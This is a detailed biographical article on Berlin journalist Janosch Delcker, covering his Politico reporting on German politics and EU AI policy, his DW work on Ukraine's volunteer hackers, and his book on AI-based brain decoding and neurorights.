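# Janosch Delcker's career in AI journalism

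## How did Janosch Delcker become a political journalist?

Janosch Delcker is a Berlin journalist, author and documentary filmmaker who specialises in artificial intelligence and its effects on society. He covered parties, elections and protests in Germany for more than two years before the news organisation Politico made him its full-time AI correspondent in January 2018. The European Union had no AI law then, so his articles follow European AI policy from an early stage.

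Delcker has spent most of his career at Politico Europe and Deutsche Welle (DW). Politico Europe, the European arm of the American company Politico, started in 2015 and covers government and policymaking, largely for people who work in or near them. DW is Germany's international public broadcaster and, by its own count, publishes in 32 languages. Delcker trained there as a young journalist and returned in 2021 as its chief technology correspondent.

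Most public information about his early years comes from his own portfolio website and from short biographies on the sites of organisations that employed him, published his work or invited him to speak. Organisations often get such biographies from the person described, so two that agree may share a source. A few independent records also cover the years up to 2017, chiefly a scholarship list, a university's notice about another student and a library catalogue. They confirm some of his account and complicate one part of it.

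### Training in Berlin and New York

Delcker lists three degrees in his portfolio: a bachelor's in media and literature studies from Humboldt University in Berlin, a master's in literature from New York University and a master's in political journalism from Columbia University's journalism school. He also held a Fulbright grant from the US government's international exchange programme, but he does not specify which of his studies it supported.

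Delcker learned journalism at an American graduate school and got his practical training at DW, a German public broadcaster. In the English half of his portfolio, he calls the 18-month DW program a "journalism fellowship", which an American reader might take for a sabbatical or a research grant. The German half uses the more exact term, *Programmvolontariat*. A *Volontariat* is a common entry-level traineeship at German newsrooms and broadcasters, in which trainees work in different departments.

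He gives no dates for any of this, but the Columbia degree is the easiest to date. In 2015 he won a scholarship from the US Foreign Press Association, which reserves such awards for foreign students at American graduate schools. He also moved from New York back to Berlin, his hometown, that year, according to The Intercept's *Janosch Delcker*, an author biography from his first years at Politico. This is consistent with his studying at Columbia in the 2014–15 academic year, though neither fact proves it.

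Delcker lists Columbia first and Humboldt last, which suggests that the list runs backwards in time and that he earned the literature master's before the journalism one. The DW traineeship could have come before, between or after the earlier degrees. It almost certainly came before autumn 2015, since he was writing for Politico by then.

### Early work, and the question of *Der Spiegel*

Delcker had already worked in several media by the time of the Intercept biography, which credits him with feature stories, radio pieces and television documentaries for outlets including *The New York Times*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* (a German national daily), Spiegel Online, DW, The Intercept itself and Deutschlandradio, the public radio organisation behind the station Deutschlandfunk. The biography does not match formats to outlets or give any titles, so it is unclear how much he did for each.

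Deutsche Welle's staff page, *Janosch Delcker*, describes him as a former "staff reporter for Politico and Der Spiegel". In his portfolio, Delcker writes only that his articles have appeared in *Der Spiegel*, Germany's best-known news magazine. He lists it in the same sentence as *The New York Times* and The Intercept, where nobody credits him with a staff job. In his German text, he calls himself a *fester* reporter at Politico, the usual word for someone on the permanent staff, but doesn't use that word for his work at *Der Spiegel*.

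The Intercept biography is also consistent with Delcker having contributed to *Der Spiegel* without being on its staff. It lists Spiegel Online, the magazine's news site, among the outlets that published his work, but names only Politico as an employer. A German journalist would be unlikely to leave a staff post at *Der Spiegel* out of his own portfolio, so DW most likely shortened a description such as "staff reporter at Politico, with articles in *Der Spiegel*" too much. He may have been on the magazine's staff briefly, but without dates or a job title, it is safer to call him a contributor.

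### The Foreign Press Association award

According to The Intercept, Delcker received a "National Award" from the US Foreign Press Association in 2015. Delcker counts it among the awards he has received for his reporting, and DW links it to his "international reporting on technology and politics". The association dates from 1918, and its text *The Award* describes it as the oldest association of foreign journalists in the United States.

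The Foreign Press Association's *Past Scholarship Awards* records something more modest, listing Delcker as one of four scholarship recipients for 2015, with Maria Sanchez Diez, Hanna Qassis and Tusha Mittal. The association's charitable arm has given more than 90 of these scholarships since 1993 to foreign students on master's courses in the United States, according to the association's *The Foreign Press Foundation*. The list has no "National Award", but because the years match, this scholarship is almost certainly the same award. The association ranked its winners in at least one earlier year, 2013, so the name may come from a category that the list omits.

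To win the Foreign Press Association scholarship, Delcker had to submit an opinion article about the coverage of policing in the United States and in his home country. Camilla Hellman, the scholarship fund's executive director, describes this requirement in DePauw University's *Tusha Mittal '06 Receives Foreign Press Association Scholarship* (2015), a May notice about another winner, who had graduated from DePauw and was then a student at Columbia's journalism school. The topic was current, less than a year after the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. The committee chose the four students whose submissions stood out.

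The notice does not name Delcker, but Hellman's account covers all four winners. His award therefore rested at least in part on an opinion article about how journalists cover the police, presumably in the United States and Germany. Hellman calls the article part of the selection process, so earlier work may also have counted. By 2023, at least, the association also asked applicants for "a record of journalistic excellence". Nothing connects the award with technology reporting, and Delcker received it almost three years before he began covering AI full-time. DW's wording on that point is wrong, or at best badly compressed.

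It was still a competitive prize for a student. The association chose four or five people a year between 2015 and 2019, and a winner in the following round received $5,000, according to Newmark J-School's *Roberto Capocelli, ’16, Wins Foreign Press Association Scholarship*. "Scholarship" would be clearer than "National Award" in a biography, because readers will probably take "National Award" to mean a prize for published journalism.

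### Covering German politics for Politico, 2015 to 2017

Delcker joined Politico in 2015, the year it opened its European operation. The new outlet wanted readers with a professional interest in politics. In a text it supplied for the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership*, Politico says that its audience includes many "thought leaders and decisionmakers" and that its European staff has over 60 journalists of more than 20 nationalities. Alongside its free site and morning newsletters, it sells Politico Pro, a subscription service for organisations that need to follow policy in detail.

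Delcker covered German and European politics from Berlin. European Sources Online, a library catalogue based in Cardiff, lists five of his Politico articles from between October 2015 and June 2017 on its author page, *Delcker, Janosch*. These are surely a small fraction of what a staff reporter writes in that time, and librarians who collect material on Europe chose them, so they are a better guide to the kind of story he covered than to how often he covered it.

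The two earliest articles date from October 2015 and concern protest. One, written with Cynthia Kroet, reported on a demonstration of more than 150,000 people against the planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States. The other, Politico's *German anti-refugee movement sparks fears* (2015), reported German officials' warnings that a resurgent far right was using that year's refugee crisis, then at its height, to incite hatred and violence. It appeared the day after thousands of supporters of Pegida, an anti-Islam movement, rallied in Dresden.

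In August 2016, Delcker wrote about Sigmar Gabriel, who led the Social Democrats (SPD), Germany's main centre-left party, and was also vice chancellor and economy minister under Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat. Gabriel was the obvious person to run against Merkel in the election due in September 2017, even though he served in her cabinet. Delcker (2016) called him the "kamikaze" candidate in a headline and described him as struggling to keep his own party content, with regional elections and a difficult party congress coming up in September 2016.

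By the end of 2016, Gabriel's prospects seemed better. Politico had reported in November that Germans would rather have Martin Schulz, a former president of the European Parliament, as the SPD's candidate. Delcker's Politico article of 29 December, *Sigmar Gabriel gaining support for chancellor bid* (2016), described a shift toward Gabriel, and a day later Politico carried a report that Schulz was backing off. On 24 January 2017, Gabriel told *Die Zeit* that he would not stand and that Schulz should replace him as both candidate and party chairman. The Local's *Vice Chancellor decides not to challenge Merkel in election* (2017) treated the news as a surprise. Polls at the time gave Merkel's party a double-digit lead.

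It would be harsh to fault the December article for this, because a report that a politician is gaining support can be accurate when published and still point to the wrong outcome a month later, especially when the decision lies with one man who has not announced it. Delcker was covering a contest within a party leadership, where reporters depend heavily on what insiders choose to tell them.

The last of the five articles is an interview that Delcker and his colleague Matthew Karnitschnig conducted in June 2017 with Christian Lindner, leader of the Free Democrats (FDP), Germany's liberal party. The FDP had lost all its seats in the national parliament in 2013 and hoped to win some back that September, possibly as a coalition partner for Merkel. In Politico's *German liberal chief targets conventional wisdom* (2017), Lindner called for a hard line on Greece and a soft Brexit, both of interest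 to readers in Brussels and London. The FDP won 10.7 percent of the vote, as Deutsche Welle later reported in a portrait of Lindner, and it returned to parliament and entered exploratory talks about joining the government.

### The first writing on AI

None of the five catalogued articles is about technology, but Delcker says he began covering AI in the mid-2010s, when people still largely regarded the field as "blue sky research", meaning research without a practical use in view. *Janosch Delcker*, a later biography for re:publica, a Berlin festival on digital society, uses nearly the same phrase and mentions a decade of AI coverage. The similar wording suggests that Delcker supplied both texts, in which case the biography does not independently support his account.

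The Intercept biography, the only profile from the period itself, describes him as a political journalist and doesn't mention AI or technology. This is weak evidence against an early start in AI reporting. A political reporter can write about a new technology occasionally without his biography mentioning it, and a catalogue of European affairs could easily omit such pieces. He may also have covered AI for one of the German outlets. But no AI article of his from before 2018 has been found, and his own word is so far the only evidence for the mid-2010s date.

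Dated work by Delcker is available from 2018, and it is recognisably that of a political reporter. *Germany’s falling behind on tech, and Merkel knows it* (Delcker, 2018) opens with a closed-door meeting that Merkel held with AI experts in late May 2018. She had just returned from China, where she had visited technology companies in Shenzhen, and she asked the experts to be frank. "I'm used to bad news," she told them, according to a participant whose recollection Delcker obtained.

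## What did he report as Politico's AI correspondent?

Delcker had been in the job for only a few months when he wrote about Merkel's meeting with AI experts. He says he became Politico's full-time AI correspondent in January 2018. In *Delcker to exit Politico*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, Thompson (2020) calls him the European artificial intelligence correspondent and says he was leaving at the end of November 2020. He therefore held the post for just under three years.

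European AI policy took shape during that time. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its first AI strategy in April 2018. An expert group it had appointed published ethics guidelines a year later. The White Paper on AI, a non-binding outline of a future law, followed in February 2020.

Only some of Delcker's articles from this period can be discussed with some confidence, because other outlets and officials described or reposted them. This partial sample favours pieces that reached well beyond Politico's own readers over routine news.

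### The claim to be first

Delcker says Politico was the first large news outlet in the world to have a full-time AI correspondent. This is clearer in the German half of his portfolio than in the English half, where he writes that Politico "became the first major publication in the world to appoint me".

His speaker biography for the Reeperbahn Festival, a music festival and conference in Hamburg, contains a stronger claim, that Politico "named him the world's first AI correspondent" in 2018. This version omits both of Delcker's qualifiers, "major" and "full-time", and attributes the claim to Politico, but no Politico announcement in those terms has been found. Thompson confirms the job title but does not call him the first AI correspondent.

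Some journalists specialised in AI before January 2018. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, covered the subject for Bloomberg until he joined OpenAI in 2016. Axios (2024), in an interview with him, described his Bloomberg beat as "AI and cloud". Cloud computing is a large subject of its own, so he is not quite a counterexample. Will Knight joined the magazine MIT Technology Review in 2008 and was its senior editor for artificial intelligence by 2019, according to its author page *Will Knight*, but it is unclear when he took on that title.

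The best candidate is Dave Gershgorn of the business news site Quartz. He started there in August 2016 and was its artificial intelligence reporter when he left in 2019, according to *Quartz's Gershgorn hired by Medium to write for its tech publication* (Roush, 2019). If he had that beat from the start, he was 17 months ahead of Delcker. Poynter (2017) reported that July that Quartz was expanding its existing AI section, Machines with Brains, with a series of 13 stories. It seems more likely than not that Gershgorn covered AI full-time before 2018, but these reports don't prove it.

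Delcker's own version could still be true if Quartz was too small to count as a major publication or if a "reporter" is not a "correspondent". But the claim would then depend on how one labels outlets and jobs, and it is hard to see why a reader should care. "The world's first AI correspondent" is too strong, and it would be safer to call him one of the first full-time AI correspondents at a large news organisation. The appointment was probably more distinctive because Politico gave the subject to a political reporter, and its readers wanted to know what governments would do about AI.

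### The van that drove itself in 1986

Delcker's best-documented article from the first year is a profile of Ernst Dickmanns, a German aerospace engineer who had built a self-driving van in the 1980s. Politico published it in July 2018. Dickmanns taught at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which is run by the German armed forces. He bought a Mercedes van, and his team fitted it with cameras, sensors and, according to InsideEVs, systems that let it control its own steering, braking and speed. His colleagues thought him "an oddball", he told Delcker, but he had a record in aerospace and they let him continue.

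The main obstacle was computing power. A car that steers by camera needs to analyse at least ten images a second, according to the profile, and in the 1980s engineers considered it an achievement to analyse one image in ten minutes. The van therefore had to analyse images about 6,000 times faster.

Dickmanns got around this by having the computer ignore most of each camera image. Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, compared the method to the way people drive, watching the edge of the lane and the car in front but paying little attention to the trees. Dickmanns's first system processed a patch of 32 by 32 pixels at a time, about a thousand points, on an Intel 8085, a simple processor from the 1970s. The software also kept a running estimate of the road's course and the van's position on it. It used this estimate to predict where the road's edges should appear in the next image, searched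 only there, and used the prediction error to correct the estimate. A small search was usually enough because a road changes little in a tenth of a second.

In 1986 the van drove itself at the university on a skidpan, a surface for practising skids. A year later it reached almost 90 kilometres per hour on a stretch of Bavarian autobahn that had not yet opened. The carmaker Daimler then approached Dickmanns, and together they got funding from a large European research project. In a demonstration in 1994 the cars drove themselves in traffic with an engineer in each driver's seat, ready to take over. "Sometimes, we would take our hands off the wheel," one of them, Reinhold Behringer, told Delcker. The following year the team sent a car more than 1,700 kilometres from Bavaria to Denmark, reaching speeds above 175 kilometres per hour. The hardware had improved a great deal by then, and one generation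 used 45 transputers, chips designed to work in parallel.

The system had limits, such as being confused by worn road markings. Whether Dickmanns was first depends on what counts as autonomous. Japanese researchers had earlier built a car that followed road markings, but InsideEVs considers it a stretch to call that car autonomous because it could not respond to other vehicles.

The article did well with technology writers. Gizmodo called it "absolutely fantastic" and reprinted several passages, but added that deciding who did something first is always complicated. Hackaday's writer was a little less enthusiastic, finding the piece not very technical and sending readers who wanted the engineering to Dickmanns's own website. Neither site named Delcker, so the story probably did more for Dickmanns's reputation than for Delcker's.

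Hackaday's writer was more interested in what the article implied about the present. Many driverless cars of 2018 relied on detailed maps and used their cameras largely to confirm what was already mapped. Dickmanns wanted vehicles that could handle unfamiliar roads, or roads that had changed since they were mapped, which matters especially to armies. Delcker had also interviewed Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Delft, who thought the field was relying too heavily on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. If that continued, she told him, "at some point, people will be disappointed". Her general point has not held up, since deep learning is behind nearly all the advances that have made AI a mass product. But the worry was reasonable in 2018, and including it made a story about an old van more relevant to current research.

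### Nemitz's case for binding law

In October 2018 Delcker wrote a social media thread about a new paper by Paul Nemitz, a senior official in the Commission's justice department. Nemitz had worked on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had begun to apply that May. In the paper, *Constitutional Democracy and Technology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he took a side in the main policy dispute of the time, over whether ethical guidelines were enough to govern AI or binding law was needed.

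Nemitz began with a few very large technology firms, which had enormous amounts of money, ran the platforms on which people debate politics, held detailed data on individuals and led AI research. He thought each of these might be tolerable alone, but that together they threatened both democracy and working markets. In his view, ethics codes could not deal with that threat because no parliament had voted for them and nobody could enforce them against an unwilling company. He left some room for ethics, but thought a legislature should settle by law any question that touched people's fundamental rights or was important to the state.

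Nemitz cited the GDPR as evidence that a law on AI could work. Opponents of regulation usually argue that law is too slow for technology, too imprecise, and bad for innovation. Nemitz replied that the EU had heard the same objections to data protection and legislated anyway. The GDPR's wording does not depend on any particular technology, so it already applied to AI systems that processed personal data, although it was not written specifically for AI. He wanted AI rules of the same kind, with real penalties.

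The comparison is helpful but limited. Data protection law has a fairly clear trigger, which is that somebody processes information about an identifiable person, but AI has no equivalent. The same image-recognition method can sort holiday photographs or pick a suspect out of a crowd, so legislators have to decide which uses deserve strict rules before writing them.

These are Nemitz's views, and Delcker did not necessarily endorse them by drawing attention to the paper. The thread shows that Delcker was following the argument for a binding AI law 16 months before the Commission outlined one.

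### AI: Decoded and the White Paper

Delcker was also the first to write AI: Decoded, Politico Europe's newsletter on AI policy. Its launch date is uncertain, but he was writing it by 2020. It was for people who needed to follow AI rules as officials developed them, and it covered speeches and consultations that would rarely get their own news story.

In 2020, for example, Delcker covered remarks by Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice president in charge of digital policy, at an event called the European AI Forum. He reported that she rejected the idea that the Commission should be gentler with technology companies because the pandemic had made everybody more dependent on digital services. She told the audience that the Commission's objectives were "more relevant than ever", and that AI could do a great deal of good but could also discriminate and amplify existing prejudice.

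Delcker then explained what the Commission had proposed that February. The White Paper divided AI into high-risk uses, which would face tough new rules, and low-risk uses, which would need less oversight. The White Paper itself generally counted an application as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where serious harm is likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system would normally meet the first condition but not the second. The Commission would treat a few uses as high-risk in any sector, including AI in recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces).

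The Commission had asked for comments and received around 1,200. Vestager referred to these in her speech and admitted, as Delcker reported, that it was hard to distinguish high-risk systems from the rest. Many respondents thought the Commission had already made up its mind, but she denied this and called for a thorough debate.

Her trouble is understandable, because a list of sectors will miss dangerous products outside them, and a phrase like "significant risk" leaves a company unsure whether its own product is covered. Two categories are also very few compared with the five levels of risk that Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel that advised the federal government, had recommended in 2019. For a company whose product only just fell into the stricter category, the definition would matter more than anything else in the law.

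Vestager's admission was therefore the most useful part of the item for Politico's readers, many of whom worked for organisations with an interest in where the line would fall, because it showed that the line was still open to argument. Delcker added hardly any opinion. He reported the speech, gave the background a newcomer would need and picked out the most important sentence. At least one national administration was reading him, since a Hungarian government website on digital freedom reposted the item under his name.

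The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, five months after Delcker left Politico. The draft built directly on the White Paper, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's commentary *Europe's Groundbreaking Draft Artificial Intelligence Act*. It still concentrated on high-risk systems but no longer relied on two categories. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes that the draft also banned certain practices outright and required transparency from some systems outside the high-risk group.

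The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the high-risk rules have been its most contested part. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the law after heavy pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration, Heesen and Ekstrand (2025) reported in *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act*. EU lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first of these rules will therefore apply to companies almost eight years after the White Paper.

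### Leaving Politico

Delcker announced his departure on Twitter in November 2020 without naming his next employer, Deutsche Welle. "I'm staying in journalism and on the tech beat," he wrote.

In her notice of his departure, Thompson describes Delcker as a former staff reporter for Spiegel Online, which had a separate newsroom from *Der Spiegel* until 2019. That makes a staff job at the website quite likely, and Deutsche Welle's description of him as a "staff reporter for Politico and Der Spiegel" looks less like a mistake. However, trade notices are often based on a journalist's own online profile, so this information, too, may come from Delcker himself.

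Melissa Heikkilä took over the AI beat and AI: Decoded, by then a weekly newsletter. According to Talking Biz News, she had been covering digital taxation, the gig economy and consumer policy for Politico, and before that she had worked for *The Economist* and the Finnish broadcaster Yle. She was to work from London and travel to Brussels regularly, as the pandemic allowed. Politico paused the newsletter in spring 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating their positions on the AI Act.

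## What did he do at Deutsche Welle, and what does he argue about AI and the mind?

According to his portfolio, Delcker became Deutsche Welle's chief technology correspondent in February 2021, a little over two months after leaving Politico. He already knew the broadcaster from his traineeship. AI was now only part of his beat, and DW's staff page lists his subjects as the overlap of politics and technology, the governance of technology, and the effect of digital technology on democracy. His readers also changed, because DW reports for a general audience abroad rather than for policy specialists.

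He also anchored documentaries on AI from around the world, according to his re:publica speaker biography, which gives no titles. His best-documented work for DW follows the volunteer hackers who joined the war in Ukraine, and has little to do with AI.

### Ukraine's cyber volunteers

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced an "IT army" on Twitter. He linked to a Telegram channel and asked people around the world to attack Russian targets online. In an opinion piece from 3 March, *Ukraine cyberwar like nothing we've seen before*, Delcker (2022) called this uncharted territory and said nobody could tell what would happen next.

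Three weeks later, DW published a longer report, *Inside Ukraine's cyber guerrilla army* (2022). It credits two of the pictures to Delcker, who very probably wrote the text too. The report opens with Jens, an IT professional in Denmark, who spent about an hour each morning attacking Russian websites before work. He took a list of targets from the Telegram channel and started a program that flooded them with fake requests until they crashed. This takes little skill, and insiders called the least experienced volunteers "script kiddies" because they ran such programs without fully understanding them. Jens knew he was breaking the law and hadn't told his wife. He had joined after seeing pictures of the bombed theatre in Mariupol.

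The IT army turned out to be several loosely connected groups. Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian cybersecurity entrepreneur, described a core of specialists who gathered intelligence for the government and admitted new members only if others vouched for them. He said there were close to a thousand of them. Two members of the hacking collective Anonymous estimated that hundreds of people were running advanced operations. Squad 303, a group that started in Poland, had built a website for sending messages to random people in Russia, and one member said more than 40 million messages were sent in the first month.

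These estimates all came from people who wanted the effort to look large. Anyone could check that the Telegram channel had over 300,000 subscribers, but subscribing to a list of targets doesn't mean attacking them. The article was right to concede that nobody knew how many hackers there were.

It also included critics' views. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law in Bremen, thought that every attack escalated the situation. Other experts worried that amateurs would hit the wrong target or provoke far more capable state hackers into striking back.

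Delcker returned to the subject in December 2023 to see what the volunteers had achieved, with Igor Burdyga contributing reporting from Kyiv. By then the IT Army had become an organised body with close ties to the government, according to DW's *Ukraine war* (2023). Fedorov's ministry, which coordinated the group, told DW that it now chose fewer but more valuable targets, mainly in finance and infrastructure. A spokesperson said the group had publicised around 130 attacks that year, which had disrupted more than 400 pro-Russian targets, and had kept a similar number of attacks quiet.

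The ministry was not a neutral source, but people outside it could see some of the effects. In late October 2023, hackers cut internet connections in Russian-occupied eastern Ukraine, and some providers needed days to restore them. The IT Army soon took credit. It had also claimed a May 2022 attack that shut down Chestny Znak, the system Russia uses to trace goods and check that they are genuine. Stefan Soesanto, a cyberdefence researcher at ETH Zürich, saw economic damage but also stressed the psychological effect on Russians, who learned that their state could not protect the services they used.

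Better organisation made the legal problem worse, because civilians who attack targets a ministry has picked are harder to tell from combatants. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned that this exposes other civilians to attack. Ukraine was reportedly preparing to bring the volunteers into its military reserve, though the ministry would not comment on progress. A cyberattack had just disrupted Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. Stas Yurasov, who runs the Ukrainian technology publication dev.ua, thought it showed that the government had neglected its official defences.

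The second article is more useful because it compares the excitement of the first weeks with almost two years of results. It rightly does not present the Kyivstar attack as the retaliation that experts had feared in 2022, since Russia was already attacking Ukraine by every other means. Much as in his AI reporting for Politico, Delcker was interested in people using a technology in a new way before governments had decided which rules applied.

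### Leaving DW

Delcker left DW in early 2025, or possibly at the very end of 2024. re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Janosch Delcker*, a notice from 25 March 2025, already describes him as DW's chief technology correspondent "until 2025". DW's staff page still listed him in that post in July 2026, apparently because DW had not updated it. Neither he nor DW appears to have publicly explained the move.

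His biographies since then call him a "tech journalist and futurist". Futurists usually write, lecture or advise about the future, and the word fits his known work from 2025, which is mostly talks. On 27 May that year he gave a half-hour talk in English on re:publica's Stage 1 about the subject of his book. The Reeperbahn Festival lists him as a past speaker, probably from later in 2025, when re:publica held a Hamburg edition with the festival. His re:publica profile still used the same description in August 2026, but no article, book or talk of his from that year has been found.

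### *Der Gedanken-Code*

The book, his first, came out with the German publisher C.H. Beck on 19 September 2024, while he was still at DW. The title means "The Mind Code", and the subtitle refers to how AI deciphers human thinking and how people can still keep control. Delcker says he spent five years on the research, so he must have begun around 2019, when he was covering AI for Politico. The work took him from Berlin to southern India and to Patagonia in Argentina, which he calls the edge of the digital world. He writes that the work moved him more than anything else in ten years of reporting on AI.

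A second edition of *Der Gedanken-Code*, at 206 pages, followed in March 2025, according to a listing by the bookseller momox books that appears to reproduce the publisher's blurb. The blurb calls Delcker Europe's first official AI correspondent, which is more modest than "the world's first", although it is unclear what "official" means here.

His subject is what he calls mind-reading AI, technology on the border between AI and neurotechnology that is getting better at analysing thoughts and feelings. Neurotechnology covers devices and methods that record or influence activity in the brain and nervous system. It includes both an implant that turns a paralysed patient's imagined words into text and a consumer headband that estimates how well its wearer is concentrating, though the two reveal very different amounts about a person. The blurb describes AI in general as a "thought-reading" technology,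 which is too broad, since a chatbot that guesses a user's mood works from what the user has typed.

Delcker argues that companies and researchers are combining AI with brain research to find out what people think and feel. He expects this to help patients, including some that doctors have so far been unable to treat. But he thinks the same ability makes people easier to manipulate, and that companies are developing it largely out of public view. He therefore wants governments to set rules soon, including new "neurorights", and gives readers practical advice for protecting themselves in the meantime.

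Nearly all of this depends on how much the technology can infer about a person's thoughts. If it can infer only a little, or only under laboratory conditions, both the potential benefits and the dangers are smaller.

### What decoders can infer

In a study from August 2025, Adrien Doerig, a neuroscientist at Freie Universität Berlin, and colleagues in Osnabrück, Minnesota and Montréal examined how the brain represents a whole scene, such as a cheerful dog on a sailboat, and not just a single object. They used recordings of eight people who had each spent many hours in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity across the brain. The participants looked at pictures of everyday scenes for three seconds at a time, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Can Large Language Models Read Our Thoughts?* (2026).

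The team then ran a written description of each picture through a large language model. The model converted each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The researchers now had two lists of numbers for each picture, one from the brain and one from the model.

They compared the lists in two ways. Representational similarity analysis checks whether pictures that produce similar brain activity also have similar embeddings. Linear regression fits a formula that predicts one list from the other. For decoding, this means finding a table of weights W such that e ≈ Wx, where x is the brain measurement and e is the embedding. Both methods worked. The model predicted activity in the higher visual cortex for new scenes, and the team could also estimate an embedding from a scan and turn it into a short caption.

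The captions described what people were looking at, not what they thought about it. The method also needs enormous amounts of data, which Doerig himself calls "rather impractical". Participants had to cooperate too. Someone who moves their tongue or does sums in their head spoils the measurements, he says, citing the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's explanation of why MRI scanners do not work as lie detectors.

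To read thoughts at will, a decoder would have to work on someone who had not spent hours supplying data, who might be resisting, and who was thinking about something other than a picture the researchers had chosen. Nothing in Doerig's study suggests that such a decoder is close.

In another study published that month, Kunz and colleagues worked with four people who had tiny electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When participants imagined saying words, their brain activity was similar to that for spoken words but weaker, and AI could decode it. But the system also picked up inner speech that participants had not meant to share, such as number words while one was silently counting, according to *Wer im Glashaus denkt …*, an article on the German medical site DocCheck. The researchers therefore added a safeguard.

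So people who agree to a device haven't necessarily agreed to share every word it can detect. The volunteers had willingly accepted surgery and taken part in the experiments, but the decoder still detected more than they intended to share. Delcker is right that mental privacy, or control over who can learn what one thinks and feels, would be a practical concern for a patient who relied on an implant all day. But "mind-reading" still seems a poor name for the technology, because most people will take it to mean secret access to a stranger's thoughts, which neither study comes close to achieving.

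Implants also provide good evidence for the medical benefits. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many could once communicate only by spelling out words letter by letter. Brain-computer interfaces that use AI now let some of them write at conversational speed or produce natural-sounding speech, according to *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), a paper on AI and brain interfaces. The paper also describes deep brain stimulation for movement disorders, in which implanted electrodes deliver small electrical pulses to the brain. Newer systems adjust the pulses to the patient's brain signals and cause fewer side effects than constant stimulation. These examples concern speech and movement, but Delcker puts mental healthcare first when he describes the benefits.

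### Manipulation and secrecy

Delcker (2025) writes in *Mind-reading AI*, the programme text for his re:publica talk, that the possible misuses range from manipulating opinions to "forms of mind control". This conflates reading brain signals with changing what someone thinks. Detecting anxiety in someone's brain signals does not change what that person believes. Somebody would have to act on the information, perhaps by showing an advertisement at the right moment, or else stimulate the brain directly. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz makes this distinction between "brain-reading" and "brain-writing" technology in a talk summarised in the Open Knowledge Foundation's *freedom of thought in the age of neurotechnology* (2026).

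Brain-writing with implanted electrodes requires surgery, so well-timed persuasion is a much more plausible way to influence a whole population. Nita Farahany, whose book *The Battle for Your Brain* covers similar ground to Delcker's, told Kennaway and Bösel in an interview that complete mind control remains science fiction. She sees a larger danger in subtle influence and in companies turning people's thoughts into a commodity. Consumer products increasingly collect data on electrical activity in the brain (EEG, recorded through the scalp) and in muscles (EMG).

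Farahany wants clear legal protection and global bans on neurotechnological warfare. Her account of the risk is more convincing than talk of mind control because it is based on devices people can already buy.

Delcker's publisher also worries about influence that doesn't require brain data. Its blurb quotes Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, on what may be the most addictive drug in human history, apparently meaning AI. Bublitz, who is more balanced, thinks chatbots could make people better thinkers by supplying knowledge and challenging their views, but that people may also let AI think for them. Delcker gave re:publica similar advice for future generations before his talk. He wants people to remember what makes each mind unique as they hand more tasks to machines.

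His complaint about secrecy is harder to judge. He writes that companies keep quiet about what they are building, but also that he got into their laboratories through years of investigation and dozens of interviews. Much of the science is public, including both of the 2025 studies. Companies do publish less than universities, but a company that keeps quiet may have either a powerful product or a disappointing one.

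Consumer neurotechnology companies' handling of customers' data is easier to check because their privacy policies are public. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for new legal protection, assessed these companies' practices in an April 2024 report. EFF, the American digital rights group, lists the report as further reading for a podcast with Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at the foundation.

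### Are new rights necessary?

Neurorights are proposed legal rights that protect the mind and brain data from intrusion and manipulation. *Superintelligence Superintimate* names three: mental privacy, cognitive liberty and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty broadly means a person's freedom to decide what happens to their own mind, including whether to use neurotechnology. Psychological continuity protects people from interventions that would disrupt their sense of who they are. Delcker's programme text calls for neurorights to protect "cognitive freedom" but does not specify which rights.

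The main objection to new rights is that existing ones may be enough. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought and private life. The GDPR applies to brain data that relates to an identifiable person, so a company that secretly recorded its customers' brain signals would already be breaking the law. The AI Act, whose beginnings Delcker covered at Politico, bans most AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in schools. New rights might add little except vague terms that courts would have to interpret. For example, a right to "psychological continuity" might unintentionally forbid successful psychotherapy, which can change a person's sense of self.

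Supporters can reply that these protections were not written with decoders in mind. Courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought requires in practice, because until recently nobody could know what someone was thinking unless that person expressed it. Data protection law also relies heavily on consent, but a customer who accepts a headset's terms can't know what the recordings will eventually reveal. A company could store them and analyse them again in five years with a better decoder.

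That is a good argument for more specific rules, but less clearly one for new human rights. In September 2024, the month Delcker's book appeared, California passed a law protecting consumer brain data by extending its existing privacy act. Bublitz argues that companies should not use data about thoughts commercially at all. A legislature could write that ban into ordinary data protection law too, and it would deal with the problem of consent because customers could not waive it.

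Consumer law would do much less to restrain the police or an army. Bublitz discussed criminal-justice and military uses with Renata Ávila of the Open Knowledge Foundation. The case for a right that binds the state is stronger for these uses, whether courts derive it from freedom of thought or parliaments write a new one. For now, a suspect in a scanner could also defend themselves more simply by doing mental arithmetic.
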